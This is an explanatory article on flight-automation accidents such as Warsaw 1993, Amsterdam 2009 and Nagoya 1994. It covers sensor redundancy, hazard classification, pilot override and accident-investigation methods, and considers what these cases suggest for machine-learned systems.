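# Automated systems in control of safety-critical functions: flight-automation accidents and what they show about AI

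## How flight automation works and how it can fail while following its design

Flight automation is the equipment that controls an aircraft's attitude, path or speed without a pilot commanding each movement. Airliners have carried autopilots since the 1930s, and in many current types computers also turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces throughout every flight. In a small number of accidents, this equipment worked as designed but still endangered the aircraft because a sensor gave false data, the designers had not foreseen the situation, or the crew could not take over in time. The best known are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Self-driving cars and air-defence missile batteries have had accidents with some of the same features.

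Automation is any system that senses, decides and acts without a person commanding each action. Engineers may write its rules by hand or fit its behaviour to data, in which case it is a machine-learned system. A system can fully meet its specification, the written statement of what it must do, and still produce an unsafe result.

### Pitch, stall and the tail

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, about fifteen degrees for many wings. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and lift falls, which is called a stall. Pilots associate stalls with low speed because a slow aircraft needs a larger angle to hold itself up, but a wing can stall at any speed if it exceeds the critical angle.

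Pitch is the angle between the nose and the horizon, while the angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the nose points 10 degrees above the horizon while the aircraft sinks along a path 20 degrees below it, the angle of attack is about 30 degrees, and the wing has stalled even though the nose is only modestly high. Pilots can read pitch from their displays, but many airliners do not show them the angle of attack, which small vanes on the side of the fuselage measure for the computers.

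The horizontal tail controls pitch. Its hinged rear part, the elevator, moves quickly when the pilot pulls or pushes the control column. On most airliners, a motor can also slowly pivot the whole horizontal tail, called the stabiliser. This adjustment, known as stabiliser trim, normally spares the pilot from having to pull or push constantly as speed and loading change. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevator, so if it moves far enough in the wrong direction, the pilot may be unable to counter it with the control column.

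### Autopilot, autothrottle and fly-by-wire

The autopilot steers the aircraft to a heading, altitude or path that the crew selects. The effect of an input depends on the autopilot's mode, so the same turn of a knob may command a descent angle in one mode and a descent rate in another. A crew that mistakes the mode gets a manoeuvre it did not want, even though the equipment is working as designed. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed. On many aircraft it can stay on when the autopilot is off, and the crew then has to keep track of what each system is doing.

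In older designs, cables and hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which combine them with data on airspeed, altitude and attitude to calculate how far each surface should move. The computers are therefore involved even when the autopilot is off and the pilot is flying by hand.

That position lets designers add envelope protection, logic that stops the aircraft from exceeding set limits whatever the pilot commands. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with a full set of such limits. Its crew cannot simply overpower them, though the limits loosen or disappear if the system switches to a backup set of control rules. On the Boeing 777, a pilot who applies enough force to the controls can go past the limit. The two designs differ in authority, which means how far and how often a system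 may move a control and whether a person can stop it. They also differ in how much they allow override, which means a person cancelling or overpowering what the automation is doing.

Airbus argues that a firm limit lets a pilot who must avoid a mountain pull fully back at once, without feeling for the edge of a stall. Critics cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive off California in 1985. The pilot recovered by pulling an estimated 5.5 times the force of gravity, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. Hard limits would have prevented that manoeuvre. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have held it level. Both sides assume that the computers have correct data. If the angle-of-attack reading is false, stall protection can push down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and it then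 matters a good deal how the pilot can override it.

### One sensor, two sensors, three

An angle-of-attack vane might jam at 25 degrees when the true angle is 5. The standard defence against such false data is redundancy, the use of several sensors or computers so that one failure does not decide the outcome.

An aircraft with three vanes might receive readings of 4.8, 5.1 and 25, the last from a jammed vane. If the computer takes the median, or middle value, it gets 5.1 and the fault does no harm. Designers prefer the median because the faulty reading would pull the average up to 11.6. If the computer reads only the jammed vane, it has nothing to compare the 25 with. If it reads two vanes and gets 5.1 and 25, it can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which is right, so the sensible response is to switch the function off and alert the crew. This is safer than relying on one vane,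 provided the aircraft can fly without the function.

As an invented example, if each vane had a one in 10,000 chance (*p*) of giving a false reading in any hour, independently of the others, a system with one vane would act on false data about once in 10,000 hours. The median of three vanes would be wrong only if at least two failed together, which has a chance of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in 100 million, in any hour. A system that compares two vanes would lose the function about twice in 10,000 hours, but would act on false data only if both vanes went wrong in the same way.

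The formula's weak point is its assumption that the vanes fail independently. If one vane failure in a hundred comes from something that affects all three vanes at once, such as ice, the chance of a common failure is one in a million per hour, more than thirty times the figure that the formula gave. If ice freezes just two vanes at the same wrong angle, taking the median discards the only correct reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs in the United States. Its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

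### Hazard classes and the assumed pilot

How much redundancy a function needs depends on how bad its failure would be. Manufacturers therefore give each possible failure a hazard classification, a rating of its worst effect, and the rating fixes how rare the failure must be. The FAA sets these upper limits:

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
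| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to work reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation made in the 1960s. The British authority responsible for Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion per flight hour.

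A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years would fly 450 million hours in all. At the maximum allowed rates, a catastrophic failure would be expected less than once in the life of that fleet, a hazardous one 45 times, and a major one 4,500 times. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however improbable it seems. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

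The same fault can receive different severity ratings depending only on how the pilots are expected to respond. If a fault drives the stabiliser nose-down and the crew are expected to notice at once and stop it, the effect is a brief increase in workload and the fault is rated major. If they are not expected to stop it in time, the effect is a dive and the fault is rated catastrophic. The tolerated frequency for a major fault is 10,000 times that for a catastrophic one.

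The FAA attaches conditions to that belief. The manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time, without exceptional skill or strength. Crew action should not replace sound system design. But the agency does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. Once the expected action has passed review, the analysis may assume that the crew will perform it satisfactorily, which in effect gives the pilot a failure rate of zero, even though the calculation includes a failure rate for every hardware component.

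This gap was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites the study in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report followed the 737 MAX crashes, in which the pilots' responses had not matched the ones Boeing assumed. In its 2024 guide, the FAA also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. This is an improvement, but it still leaves the likelihood of a late or missing response to judgement.

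### Three ways to fail

Take a simple imaginary function: whenever the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold, lower the nose. It can go wrong in three ways.

A component can break. If the vane jams at 25 degrees, for example, the function acts on the false reading. Engineers know roughly how often vanes jam, so they can estimate the odds of this failure and add more vanes.

The software can differ from its specification. For example, a programmer might type "below" where the specification has "above", or the code might mishandle a rare input. Extra computers don't help if they all run the same program, but testing the program against the specification can in principle expose the mistake.

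The software can also meet a specification that is wrong for the situation. Suppose the specification requires the software to lower the nose when the angle-of-attack reading is high, but doesn't cover false readings. The software will pass every test that engineers derive from the specification, because those tests check only what it requires. Someone has to ask whether the requirement itself is right, and consider what would happen if the sensor's vane jammed.

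The FAA uses "failure" for a broken component and "error" for a mistake in the code or requirements. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one. The distinction matters because the probability targets work only for parts with a known failure rate, and no such rate exists for a wrong requirement. For errors, the agency relies instead on development assurance, a planned process of writing, reviewing and checking requirements and code, since exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. This process should be more rigorous when the possible effect of a malfunction is worse. An optimistic assumption about how pilots will respond can make that effect seem less severe, which permits more frequent failures and reduces the scrutiny that might have caught a bad requirement.

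Accidents usually involve more than one of these three problems. For example, a sensor vane breaks, which is an ordinary failure, and software that follows an inadequate specification responds to the false reading by putting the aircraft into a dive. Replacing the vane repairs the broken part but leaves the design error in place.

### Why hand-written logic matters to people who write about AI

In most of the flight systems in these accidents, engineers wrote each condition and threshold by hand, and none of that logic was learned from data. The NTSB, for example, describes the rule at the centre of the 737 MAX crashes in one short paragraph.

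People who write about AI still use these cases, with some justification. A false input causes harm regardless of how the rule that acts on it was created. The same is true of a specification that omits the situation at hand, or a system with so much authority that its supervisor has only seconds to intervene. Aviation accidents are also unusually well documented, because flight recorders preserve what the automation and the crew did and investigators publish long reports.

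The comparison is weaker for diagnosis and repair. An engineer who finds a bad rule in hand-written logic can rewrite it and work out the consequences. A machine-learned system usually has no single line to rewrite, often has no full specification, and is hard to predict on inputs unlike its training data. We can therefore learn more from the flight accidents about how people supervise automation, and how designers choose its inputs and powers, than about how a learned system will behave internally.

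### What an accident investigation is for

Most of the evidence on the flight accidents comes from investigations under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of these investigations is to prevent future accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Courts may do so in separate proceedings.

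The state where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative, so the manufacturer's home country usually takes part. Those states also see the draft report. The investigating state should append any of their comments that it does not accept, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), by IATA, which represents airlines, and IFALPA, which represents pilots' associations. The appended comments show where the official parties disagreed about the same data.

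The NTSB ends its accident reports with a short statement of "probable cause" and may add contributing factors. Other agencies list only contributing factors. Annex 13, as quoted in IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), defines causes as the actions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.

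Suppose a vane jams, a function that relies on that vane alone lowers the nose, and the crew run out of time to recover. A statement of probable cause has to put one factor first, and readers would understand the crash quite differently depending on whether that was "the crew's failure to recover" or "a design that depended on one sensor". A list of contributing factors can include the vane, the design and the crew's response, since a change in any of them would have made the crash less likely.

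IFALPA wants the word "causes" removed altogether. It argues that journalists read only the paragraph on causes, and that this leads to blame. It names Australia, Brazil and New Zealand among the countries whose investigators avoid the term. The federation represents pilots, whom such paragraphs often name, so it has an interest in the matter, but it is probably right about how people read reports. However, if a list of factors doesn't show how much each one mattered, the manufacturer can point to the crew's entry and the airline to the manufacturer's. A reader who wants to know which change would have prevented the most harm then has to work it out from the analysis.

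## Computers that misjudged whether the aircraft was landing: Warsaw 1993 and Amsterdam 2009

Some functions on an airliner are safe only on the ground or in the last moments before touchdown. No single sensor detects a landing, so the computers infer it from measurements such as the load on the wheels or the height above the terrain. They can recognize a landing too late or too early. At Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran along the runway for nine seconds without effective braking because it had not yet met the computers' conditions for a landing. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was still high on the approach when a false height reading caused its computers to reduce engine thrust as if it were about to touch down. In both aircraft, the computers followed rules that engineers had written by hand.

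### Nine seconds on the runway at Warsaw

Lufthansa flight 2904 reached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board, just as a cold front was crossing the airport. A landing airliner has three main means of stopping. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing and destroy its lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' airflow forwards. The wheel brakes need that weight on the tyres to grip. The official account, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions for the spoilers and reversers once the pilots had selected them:

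- The spoilers extended if both main landing gears carried enough load to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both main gears turned faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
- The reversers opened only if both main gears had compressed their shock absorbers.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition. They worked once the wheels on both sides reached 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

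The crew had heard reports of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, on the final approach. They added 20 knots to the normal approach speed of 130 as a precaution, which Lufthansa's manual allowed. Airbus's own manual allowed 15. The tower reported a wind that would have been mostly a headwind, but the front had already turned it, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots against a limit of 10. Its airspeed 50 feet above the runway was 159 knots. The pilot had banked to the right to counter the crosswind he expected, so the right main gear touched first. The flight recorder gives the rest:

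| Time (UTC) | Distance past runway threshold | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot sets the reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
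| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

The aircraft covered 755 m, more than a quarter of the runway, between the touchdowns of its two main gears. The pilot pressed the brakes straight after the first touchdown and, when nothing happened, asked his colleague to help. The brakes started working about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth embankment 90 m further on and caught fire. The training captain in the right-hand seat died on impact, and a passenger died in the smoke.

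The aircraft's bank explains only part of the delay. Clive Leyman, an engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear, reconstructed the landing from the official data in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that when the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each, so the aircraft would not have met the condition at that point even with its wings level. Leyman estimated that the delay in a wings-level landing would have been about four seconds.

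The wheel-speed condition should have covered a light touchdown like this one, but the left wheels were not yet pressing on the runway and the right wheels were aquaplaning, or sliding over standing water without spinning up. High speed made both problems worse by keeping weight off the shock absorbers and helping the tyres ride on the water. The spoilers needed only one of two conditions to extend, but a single landing could fail to meet both, much as ice can disable several sensors at once. The rule was also somewhat circular, because the spoilers are there to put weight on the wheels, but unless the wheels were turning fast, the spoilers could not extend until that weight was already there.

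### Why reversers are locked in flight

The lock protects against a much worse accident. On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, was climbing away from Bangkok when the reverser on its left engine opened without any command from the crew. This disturbed the airflow over the left wing, which lost much of its lift. The aircraft rolled, dived and broke up, and all 223 people on board died. The Thai investigators could not establish what had opened the reverser. During certification, Boeing and the FAA had accepted that a crew could control a 767 with one reverser open, based on tests at low speed and low power. At climb power, the Lauda crew had only a few seconds to react. Boeing later added another lock to the reverser.

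Whoever writes the conditions for a reverser therefore has reason to err on the strict side. A strict rule may keep the reverser shut on the runway when the crew need it, which lengthens the stopping distance, but a looser one may let it open in the air, which is likely to destroy the aircraft. The A320 was not unusual in this respect. The Independent reported during the Warsaw inquiry that most passenger aircraft used switches triggered by weight on the landing gear.

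Even a strict rule can cause the error it is meant to prevent. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) describes an A320 that bounced several times on landing. The captain decided to take off again after the reversers had opened. At that moment the left main gear was in the air, and the engine software would not close the left reverser without weight on the wheels. The crew briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided leaving the runway, then flew a circuit on one engine and landed.

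### Would an override have stopped the aircraft?

The crew at Warsaw knew almost at once that they had no braking, but according to the Polish commission, they had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The commission recommended that Airbus study a way to use both in an emergency, even if the aircraft had not met the conditions for unlocking them.

Leyman calculated roughly how much that would have helped. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, but his model put the aircraft at 70 knots after 2,828 m, almost exactly where it actually reached that speed. In the model, the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop, and Leyman took the available length as 2,830 m. He then changed one factor at a time. With a tailwind of 10 knots, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,955 m, still too far. If the spoilers and brakes had worked as soon as the nose wheel and one main gear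 were down, it would have stopped after 2,745 m. If its airspeed at 50 feet had been 20 knots above normal instead of 29, it would have stopped after 2,700 m. Those last two were the only single changes in his table that kept the aircraft on the runway.

So an override could have prevented the overrun, but only if the crew had activated it quickly. In the model, removing the delay shortened the stopping distance by 415 m, or at least 45 m for each second, and left a margin of 85 m. Activating an override two seconds later than Leyman assumed would have used up that margin. The pilot moved the reverser levers within a second of the nose wheel touching, so an override built into those levers might have worked. With a separate switch, he would have had to work out why the brakes weren't working and then find the switch. That would probably have taken too long to keep the aircraft on the runway,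 though the override could still have reduced the speed of the impact with the embankment.

Handing this decision to the crew is difficult because they can be mistaken too. The pilots at Warsaw mistakenly believed that both main gears were down. Acting on that belief would have done no harm at Warsaw, because the spoilers would have pressed the left gear onto the runway. In a high bounce, however, a crew with the same mistaken belief could open the reversers in the air. Lauda Air 004 has less bearing on this question, since no pilot had commanded the reverser. That accident is a reason for strong locks against faults, but it doesn't settle what a deliberate command should be able to do.

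The alternative is to improve the rule. Leyman noted that the larger Airbus A330 and A340 required only one main gear and the nose gear to be down. He had also heard informally that Airbus later changed the A320's logic to reduce lift partially at touchdown while leaving enough for the crew to take off again. This logic needs no decision from the pilot, and reducing lift only partially does less damage if the computer is wrong.

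Engineers could calculate the effect of such changes because the rule was short and hand-written. With a machine-learned touchdown detector, they would have to test a modified version on many landings. Someone would still have to decide which of the two errors was worse.

### The commission's causes and Ladkin's

The Polish commission named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause of the accident. The crew had not reacted to the tailwind shown on their displays and had continued a landing they could still have abandoned. The commission added that the crew's actions were "affected" by design features of the aircraft that limited their use of the brakes, and by a manual with too little information on landing distances. This is a strange way to describe the design's part, because the spoilers and reversers would have stayed shut for those nine seconds whatever the crew did.

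Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, also thought that the commission had reasoned badly, but for a different reason. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) took the facts from the commission's own report and worked backwards from the deaths and the damage, looking at each step for the events or conditions that were causal factors. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they counted A as a causal factor in B if B does not happen in a possible world that lacks A but otherwise differs from ours as little as possible. The resulting graph leads back to a set of starting points for which the report gives no further cause.

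The embankment, for example, passes the test because the aircraft would probably have slid to a stop on open ground without it. The airport authority had built it for radio equipment, and nothing else in the sequence explains why it was there. It is therefore one of sixteen starting points, along with the braking logic, the crew's handling of the approach, the weather-reporting system and the condition of the runway surface. A later textbook chapter, *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, attributes most of the damage and injury to the collision with the embankment.

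The commission left the embankment and the runway surface out of its statement of causes. The Polish authorities were responsible for both and also ran the investigation. Höhl and Ladkin point this out but draw no conclusion from it. Their criticism is mostly fair, but the commission did list the embankment among its findings. It also recommended that the authorities describe the embankment in the published information on the airport, though it did not propose moving it.

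The test has the weakness that it lists contributing factors without ranking them. Höhl and Ladkin accept this, and quote John Stuart Mill's view that no single condition can rightly be called the cause to the exclusion of the others. Leyman's stopping distances are more useful for deciding what to change first. He argued that it was somewhat more reasonable to call the high speeds the cause than the braking logic, because they existed before the braking sequence began. If the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, both shock absorbers would have compressed in a level landing and the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,225 m. But he too thought it unhelpful to single out one item.

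Leyman had already argued the point with Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist at City University in London. According to Ladkin (1996), Mellor held that any system that behaves undesirably has a design fault. Leyman replied that pilots must use a system reasonably, since no design can tolerate every departure from its limits. Ladkin looked instead to the requirements specification. Engineers have only rules of thumb for finding gaps in it, and no proof that they have found them all.

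Leyman calculated that the braking logic at Warsaw would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20 knots, which left three for gusts, even though pilots were adding the speed because of the weather. Airbus's limit of 15 knots would have left eight. Neither the logic nor the manual looks unreasonable by itself, but together they left too little margin. I therefore put more weight on the design than the commission did, although the crew could have avoided the accident by flying another approach.

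### A false height near Amsterdam

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Schiphol from Istanbul on 25 February 2009 with 135 people on board. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat to gain experience on the route, with the captain instructing him from the left and a third pilot observing. The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. During the approach, the right one read correctly, but the left one gave a height of minus 8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

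The autothrottle normally took its height from the left altimeter. It would switch to the right one only if the left system detected an error in its own reading, and that system had marked minus 8 feet as valid. As the aircraft began to follow the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads to the runway, the autothrottle entered "retard flare" mode, which closes the throttles for touchdown. This mode normally starts below 27 feet. The false height met that condition, the flaps were already far enough down to meet another, and thrust fell to idle.

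The autothrottle was now set for touchdown, but the first officer was using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter and continued to follow the glide path. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain lift.

The displays showed "RETARD". At 750 feet, the speed dropped below the 144 knots that the crew had selected. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. None of the three pilots reacted until 460 feet, when the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned them of an approaching stall. Descending from 750 to 460 feet normally takes about 25 seconds.

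The first officer immediately pushed the column and the throttle levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. It was disconnected from the captain's side, but nobody applied thrust then. The levers went fully forward nine seconds after the stick shaker had started. By then the aircraft had stalled, and the remaining 350 feet were not enough to recover. The aircraft hit a field 1.5 km short of the runway, and nine people died, including all three pilots.

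Comparing the aircraft's two altimeters would have revealed a disagreement of hundreds of feet, and the autothrottle could then have switched off and alerted the crew. But this design used the second altimeter only if the first detected its own fault. Boeing's later MCAS function on the 737 MAX also acted on a single sensor, and a machine-learned controller with only one input would be just as vulnerable to a faulty reading.

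### The Safety Board, Boeing and Dekker

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the faulty altimeter had led the autothrottle to reduce thrust too soon. It attributed the drop to stall speed to the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch, and found that they had not carried out the stall recovery correctly. Aviation Week's *Dutch Safety Board cites 'convergence of circumstances' in 2009 THY 737 crash* lists two further causes from the final report, an unstabilised approach and insufficient directions from air traffic control. Turkish Airlines required crews to abandon an approach in poor visibility if they had not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet, but this crew were still working through the checklist when the stick shaker started.

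The Board also criticised Boeing. In 2004 the company had added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, telling them not to use the autopilot or autothrottle associated with a faulty radio altimeter for the approach and landing. But the manuals for use in flight contained no procedure for a faulty altimeter. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and that this one gave no fault warning. It also said the fault was too complex for one checklist to cover every case. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place, but thought Boeing should have told pilots some other way in 2004, and Boeing could not explain why it had not.

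Boeing's reply is a reasonable objection to a checklist but a weak defence of the design, since the fault was hard to identify partly because the design included no comparison between the altimeters. In its summary, the Board names the altimeter's malfunction as the start of the sequence and gives less prominence to the decision to let one altimeter control the thrust.

The Board had commissioned a separate study of the crew's actions from Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) was ready some ten months before the final report, but the Board did not publish it until 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes had renewed interest in the case. Dekker explained the pilots' late reaction by the aircraft's design and their training. The Board's findings support much of this explanation. It accepted that the crew could not have known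 that the false height was reaching the autothrottle, and that their training had not given them the information to understand its significance. Idle thrust also did not look wrong at first, because the aircraft had joined the glide path from above and needed it to descend and slow down.

Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays an investigation by The New York Times, which found that unpublished expert reports had faulted Boeing for "risky design choices and faulty safety assessments". "Buried" is too strong for the 2004 warning, which the Board discussed at the front of its report. The word better fits the single-altimeter design, which gets much less attention in the Board's summary than in the later debate.

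Others think even the Board was too easy on the pilots. James Albright, who runs a website on flight safety, says it treated them almost as bystanders. He writes that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could trigger the retard mode in flight, but judged that the cockpit had more than enough indications to alert a crew. He adds that the same aircraft had gone into the mode on two earlier flights. Lacagnina (2010), in a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, likewise puts the crew's failure to heed the loss of speed and their uncoordinated recovery first.

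The two earlier flights support both sides. They ended safely, so the fault did not have to cause a crash, but they also show that it was recurring. If a manufacturer relies on crews to catch a recurring fault, a crew will eventually miss it. Three pilots were in the cockpit, so it is hard to blame one person's lapse for the failure to notice the speed. The Board was right that the pilots should have noticed, but that finding is of little use to designers unless they also ask, as Dekker did, why the pilots did not.

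### An override that lasted only as long as the pilot's hand

The crew near Amsterdam had the override that the crew at Warsaw lacked. They could push the throttle levers forward or disconnect the autothrottle at any time. The Board found that the aircraft would have continued to fly normally if they had applied full power and lowered the nose as soon as the stick shaker started, at 460 feet. Overriding earlier in the approach would have been easy, but the pilots lacked a reason to do so until the warning, which left them very little time. Later experiments on people who monitor automation suggest that this difficulty is common.

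The override design also mattered because moving the levers by hand did not disconnect the autothrottle, so the first officer's correction lasted only while he held them. A pilot who pushes the levers forward at a stall warning wants power, and the autothrottle could be designed to disconnect in response. That would have preserved the first officer's correction when the captain took control, but it would not have helped anyone notice the falling speed sooner.

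## Crew and machine in disagreement: Nagoya 1994 and Überlingen 2002

The first officer's correction near Amsterdam lasted only while his hand was on the levers, but overriding the autopilot on the Airbus A300-600 could have a lasting and dangerous effect. In April 1994, the crew of an A300-600 approaching Nagoya in Japan pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed the tail to raise it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, and 264 people died. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a crew received a command to climb from their collision-avoidance computer and an instruction to descend from a controller. They descended and hit an aircraft whose crew was also descending, as their own computer had commanded. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

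The two accidents led to opposite rules. After Nagoya, the authorities required that a firm push on the control column disconnect the autopilot. After Überlingen, pilots had to follow the collision-avoidance computer even when a controller told them otherwise. Both systems again used hand-written logic.

### A hundred seconds at Nagoya

The first officer of China Airlines flight 140, arriving from Taipei with 271 people on board, was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. The lever sits below the knob of the thrust levers and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when he grips the knob. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs what followed.

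Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which one, but thought he may have hoped to regain the glide path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots engaged in that mode and began to raise the nose.

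The first officer was still pushing the column forward, as the captain had told him to, which moved the elevator nose-down. Meanwhile, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up in about 18 seconds, nearly to its limit. Although the stabiliser is larger than the elevator, the two inputs at first roughly cancelled out, and with reduced thrust the aircraft resumed its descent.

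The first officer pressed the trim switch three times, probably to relieve the force on the column, but the switch did nothing while an autopilot was engaged. After 31 seconds he disconnected both autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. The trim switch was now usable, but the stabiliser did not move for another 22 seconds.

By then the aircraft had slowed and its angle of attack had passed 11.5 degrees, which triggered another function, "alpha floor", that applies full thrust to prevent a stall. The A300's engines hang below the wing, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further when the stabiliser was already raising it. The captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. He reduced thrust, then gave up the landing and applied full thrust again. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees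 above the horizon. The aircraft stalled, fell from about 1,700 feet and hit the ground beside the runway, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

### Why pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot

Airbus had given pilots a way to overpower an autopilot that malfunctioned and drove a control surface the wrong way. If a pilot pushed with a force of about 20 kg, a mechanical limiter released the elevator from the autopilot's motor until he let go. But the autopilot stayed engaged throughout and kept control of the stabiliser. As the pilot's push took the aircraft away from the climb that the autopilot was set to fly, the autopilot trimmed nose-up to restore the climb, and this opposing trim increased the longer he pushed.

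In most other modes, a push of 15 kg disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had introduced this feature in 1988 but exempted go-around mode and the final part of an automatic landing, possibly because an accidental disconnection is most dangerous near the ground. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew in Florida were busy with a faulty landing-gear light when one of them probably nudged the column and released the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed the descent, and 101 people died. The exemption may have guarded against a real danger, but it also meant that the same push had different effects in different modes.

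Leaving go-around mode was harder than the crew seem to have realised. The captain pointed out twice more that it was still active, and the commission inferred that the first officer had pressed only the button for landing mode. To cancel go-around completely, a pilot first had to select both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode, which the manual did not make clear. If the pilot changed only the vertical mode, "GO AROUND" could disappear from the display while part of the function remained active.

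Nothing directly alerted the pilots to the stabiliser's movement. A trim wheel beside each of them turned with it, but the cockpit was dark and they were watching the runway. In the original design, a warning sounded when the stabiliser moved in manual or automatic flight. The British authorities had asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled the warning whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought a continuous sound would have made the crew suspect a problem.

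### Three earlier incidents and a modification that could wait

Three other crews had already pushed against the autopilot in the same way. In 1985, the crew of an A300-600 apparently thought the autopilot was off and pushed against it while it was holding an altitude. The nose later rose to 24 degrees. At Helsinki in January 1989, the captain of an older A300 triggered the go levers by mistake and pushed on the controls to avoid a steep climb. The nose reached 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

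The most extreme case happened at Moscow on 11 February 1991, on an Airbus A310 of Interflug, the former East German airline. A controller told the crew to abandon their approach, and they deliberately selected go-around mode. The lightly loaded aircraft climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column forward to limit the climb, and the autopilot countered by trimming the stabiliser nose-up. The autopilot then changed mode and his push disconnected it, but the stabiliser stayed 12 degrees nose-up. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again, four times in all, reaching a greater height each time. The crew believed the autopilot was still engaged. They regained control after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim.

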